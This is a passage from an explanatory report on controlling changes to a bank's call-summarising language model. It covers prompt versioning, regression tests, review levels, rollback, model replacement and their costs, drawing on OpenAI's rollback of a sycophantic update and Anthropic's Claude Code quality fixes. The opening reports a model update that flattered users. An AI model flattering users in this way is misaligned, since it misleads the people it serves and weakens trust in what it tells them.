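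The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched anyway. The problem was clear two days after the rollout, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap. The next day it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

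OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behavior problems, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also promised to announce subtle updates, since it had not proactively announced this one. An equivalent blocking rule for the summarizer would let experienced complaints staff delay a release because the new summaries read oddly, even if the pass rate has improved.

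### Claude Code's settings and prompt

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, confirms that a reasoning-effort setting and a prompt edit were two of three causes of declining quality in its coding tool:

| Change | Reason | What went wrong | Live in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | Long delays made the tool seem frozen | Users found it less intelligent | March 4 to April 7 |
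| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | To resume sessions faster | A bug kept clearing it every turn, so the model seemed forgetful | March 26 to April 10 |
| Prompt line limiting the length of responses | The new model was wordy | Coding quality fell | April 16 to 20 |

Anthropic had seen slightly lower intelligence at medium effort in its own tests and accepted the trade-off. It tested the prompt line for several weeks and measured no decline. It later removed prompt lines one at a time and used a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

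The investigation was slow because the three changes affected different users at different times, and at first the complaints looked like normal variation. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic now runs broad tests on each model for every change to the tool's system prompt, and plans gradual rollouts for any change that might reduce intelligence. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact version that customers have.

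Customers who called the models directly were unaffected. Pinning the model version would not have protected users of the tool, because Anthropic also controlled the tool's prompt and default settings. A bank that buys a finished assistant is in the same position as those users.

### Moving a prompt to another model

Karpo and Chernodub started with one hand-written prompt for correcting grammar, then optimized it separately for four models and ran every version on all four. The scores below combine precision and completeness, with more weight on precision:

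| Prompt | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 50.74 | 55.80 | 57.56 | 55.23 |
| Optimized for Qwen | 52.28 | 54.92 | 58.52 | 56.66 |
| Optimized for GPT | 42.24 | 57.40 | 58.04 | 58.17 |
| Optimized for Claude | 45.52 | 56.97 | 59.47 | 58.22 |
| Optimized for Gemini | 23.64 | 54.13 | 58.36 | 59.04 |

Every model did best with its own prompt. Most prompts transferred between the three commercial models still beat the starting prompt, but the Gemini prompt cut Qwen's score by more than half. With the starting prompt, Gemini tended to correct too much, so its optimized prompt restricted what it could change. Qwen was already finding only 30% of the errors and found 7% with the Gemini prompt, which shows that an instruction that fixes one model's fault can worsen the opposite fault in another.

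The size of the drop is uncertain because Karpo and Chernodub ran each combination only once, and Qwen corrected 15 sentences at a time with the Gemini prompt but 5 at a time with the starting prompt. However, Qwen also corrected 15 sentences at a time with the GPT and Claude prompts and scored above 42 with both, so batch size alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

Losses this large seem unusual. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved optimized prompts between 11 models on 400 reasoning questions, and accuracy fell by an average of 1.4%, though about one answer in ten changed. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts optimized for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped two other models too, though generally less than they helped DeepSeek-V3, and a few did worse than the original prompts. Short prompts may carry more risk. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut prompts to the minimum that worked for one model,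 and one of these prompts failed on all five other models.

A prompt borrowed from another model sometimes improves performance. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports that a prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on chess puzzles from 14.49% to 17.59%. However, *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites earlier work in which the best templates did not transfer even within one model family. The old prompt is therefore a reasonable first candidate for a new model, as long as the developers test it.

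Tursio's experience is the closest to a bank's. Its prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally and infers less, so it omitted steps that the older model had included without explicit instructions. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added messages that Tursio's software could not read. With rewritten prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

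Tripathi and colleagues recommend testing and rewriting a prompt until it passes every test. This is a good way to repair a prompt, but it turns the tests into a development set, so a bank should then test the repaired prompt on fresh calls.

### One record for the whole specification

Dingler treats a prompt as a software artifact with an owner and a change history. The artifact includes the examples, the formatting and retrieval code, the decoding settings and the identity of the model, and changing any of these creates a new version. For the summarizer, one version number should cover:

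- the foundation model and adapter, each with a checksum, which is a short code computed from a file that changes if the file does
- the full text placed before the transcript, including anything other software adds
- every setting sent to the model, including those left at their defaults
- the versions of the serving software, the speech-recognition software and any inserted documents
- the test results, the person who approved the version, and its permitted use

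The production software should compute a checksum of the fixed text immediately before sending it to the model, and stop if the checksum differs from the approved one. This would catch an unauthorized edit like the one to Grok's prompt in May, and added instructions like those in July. Preventing any one person from both editing and releasing a prompt also helps.

### A fixed regression set

A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. The bank could keep 200 transcripts for this, separate from the development and held-out sets, with the key facts of each call written down in advance. These would include 150 ordinary calls and 50 difficult ones, such as calls with two complaints, a refused refund or a recording that cuts out. The bank should also add every call that has caused a serious error to the difficult group.

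Software runs the old and new versions and compares the facts in their summaries. People then read only the summaries where the facts differ. Reading 40 of these takes about seven hours and costs $400.

The pass rule needs to exist before anyone sees the results. A reasonable one has three parts:

1. No summary is missing or cut off.
2. The new version makes no serious error that the approved version avoided.
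3. On the 150 ordinary calls, the new version's losses exceed its gains by no more than five.

If the old version passes 90% of ordinary calls and the correlation between the two versions' marks is 0.5, an equally good new version would fail the third part about 7% of the time. A version that is truly ten points worse would fail it 98% of the time, but one three points worse would fail it only 40% of the time. Quick tests therefore catch most broken releases but often miss slight declines.

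### Which changes need which review

| Change | Review | Extra checks |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling or layout of the prompt | Quick | None |
| Serving software or processors | Quick | Comparison of the two environments |
| Inserted refund policy | Quick | Calls about the changed rule |
| Instruction or example in the prompt | Partial | Removal of the new line, to see its effect |
| Temperature, reasoning effort or length limit | Partial | Repeated runs and missing answers |
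| Speech-recognition software | Partial | Names and amounts |
| Retraining, even with the same recipe | Full | Probes outside the task, and another seed |
| Foundation model or its version | Full | Old prompt and a rewritten one |
| New use or new readers of the summaries | Full | New rating of the worst plausible error |

A quick review consists of only the regression test. A partial review adds a paired comparison on the held-out set. Marking this comparison costs up to $5,000, because the approved version is already marked and only the new version needs marking. A full review involves marking both versions on 500 fresh calls, at a cost of about $10,000, and repeating any earlier tests the change affects. If a change fails the regression test in a quick review, it needs a partial review. A new serious error stops the release.

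These levels are a matter of judgment. The OCC's framework also suggests reassessing a use when material changes occur, according to Morrison Foerster.

Some events should trigger a review even if nobody has changed the specification. Examples are an alarm from the daily test, a jump in the number of summaries that staff correct, and a new product that customers start calling about.

### Rolling back

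The last approved version should stay installed, and engineers should practice returning to it. They need to restore all its components together, because an old prompt with a new adapter may be a combination that nobody has tested. One named person on duty should have the authority to return to the approved version without waiting for a committee.

An emergency edit to the prompt, like the one OpenAI made before its rollback, may be faster than rolling back, but it still creates a new version that needs a quick test the same day.

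Rolling back doesn't correct summaries that staff have already read. At 2,000 calls a week, a fault that lasts one working day affects about 400 calls, and the version number stored with each summary shows which ones to recheck. The bank could limit the damage by releasing the new version gradually, starting with a tenth of calls, or about 200, in the first week.

A bank can't return to a rented model that the vendor has shut down. If the new model fails, complaint staff may have to read call transcripts until the developers fix it. Reading 400 transcripts a day at ten minutes each would take about 67 hours of staff time.

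### Replacing the summarizer's foundation model

Suppose the developer of the summarizer's foundation model stops supporting it, and the next release of the bank's serving software won't run it. The bank holds the weights, so it can keep running the summarizer on the old software for now, but it would go without security fixes. The adapter fits only the old weights, so the bank can't move it to a new model.

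The developers first run the current prompt on the new model without fine-tuning, which shows what the change breaks. Then they rewrite the prompt, and finally they train a new adapter on the examples they already have. People mark 300 development summaries for each new option:

| Version | Passes out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Current summarizer | 273 |
| New model, current prompt | 258 |
| New model, rewritten prompt | 275 |
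| New model, rewritten prompt and new adapter | 277 |

Fine-tuning now adds only two passes, which could easily be due to chance. The developers decide to use only the rewritten prompt, because it leaves no training run to validate or repeat.

The validators draw 500 recent calls for the final test, since the developers have by now seen many of the old held-out failures. The current summarizer passes 448 and the new version passes 455. They differ on 55 calls, of which only the new version passes 31 and only the current one passes 24. The new version's pass rate is 1.4 points higher, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 4.3, which meets the earlier rule that the lower end be no worse than −3 points. The Wilson interval for the new version's pass rate has a lower end of 88.2%, above the required 85%.

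But in three of the 24 new failures, an employee offers to ask about a refund and the summary says the bank promised one. The current summarizer got all three right, so the release stops. The developers add an instruction to report a promise only when the employee commits to it, and they add similar calls to the development and regression sets. Because they changed the prompt after seeing these results, the validators need another 500 fresh calls. The new version makes no such error on them, although by the formula for rare errors, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

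Altogether, people mark 2,900 summaries, which takes 483 hours and costs $29,000. Two full-time reviewers would need six weeks. If a vendor gives three months' notice, that leaves about seven weeks for all the other work, so a bank that rents its model should start as soon as the notice arrives.

### What frequent review costs

If the developers make 24 small prompt edits a year, giving each a full review would cost about $240,000, several times the summarizer's first-year cost. It might also reduce safety, because developers would look for ways around the review or save up their edits and release them together, which makes a fault harder to trace.

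Skipping review is a poor alternative. Dingler argues that companies test prompts too little because every test run costs money, whereas tests of ordinary code are almost free to repeat, and because the harm from an untested prompt stays hidden until something goes wrong. An edit that lowers the summarizer's pass rate by ten points produces 200 more bad summaries a week. At $10 for each reread, that costs $2,000 a week, or about $10,000 if it lasts as long as Claude Code's lower effort setting did. A $400 quick test is worth running if even one edit in 24 would cause a loss that large, even before counting any harm to customers.

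Small declines are harder to detect. Six edits that each lower the pass rate by half a point could all pass a quick test, yet together they lower it by three points. Developers should compare each edit with the version that last passed a full review, as well as with the previous edit. Once a year, the validators can also run that approved version and the current one on 900 fresh calls. This gives them about an 80% chance of detecting a three-point drop and costs $18,000 in marking. With the 24 quick tests, the total is $27,600 a year, plus the cost of a partial review for any edit that changes what the model is prompted to do.
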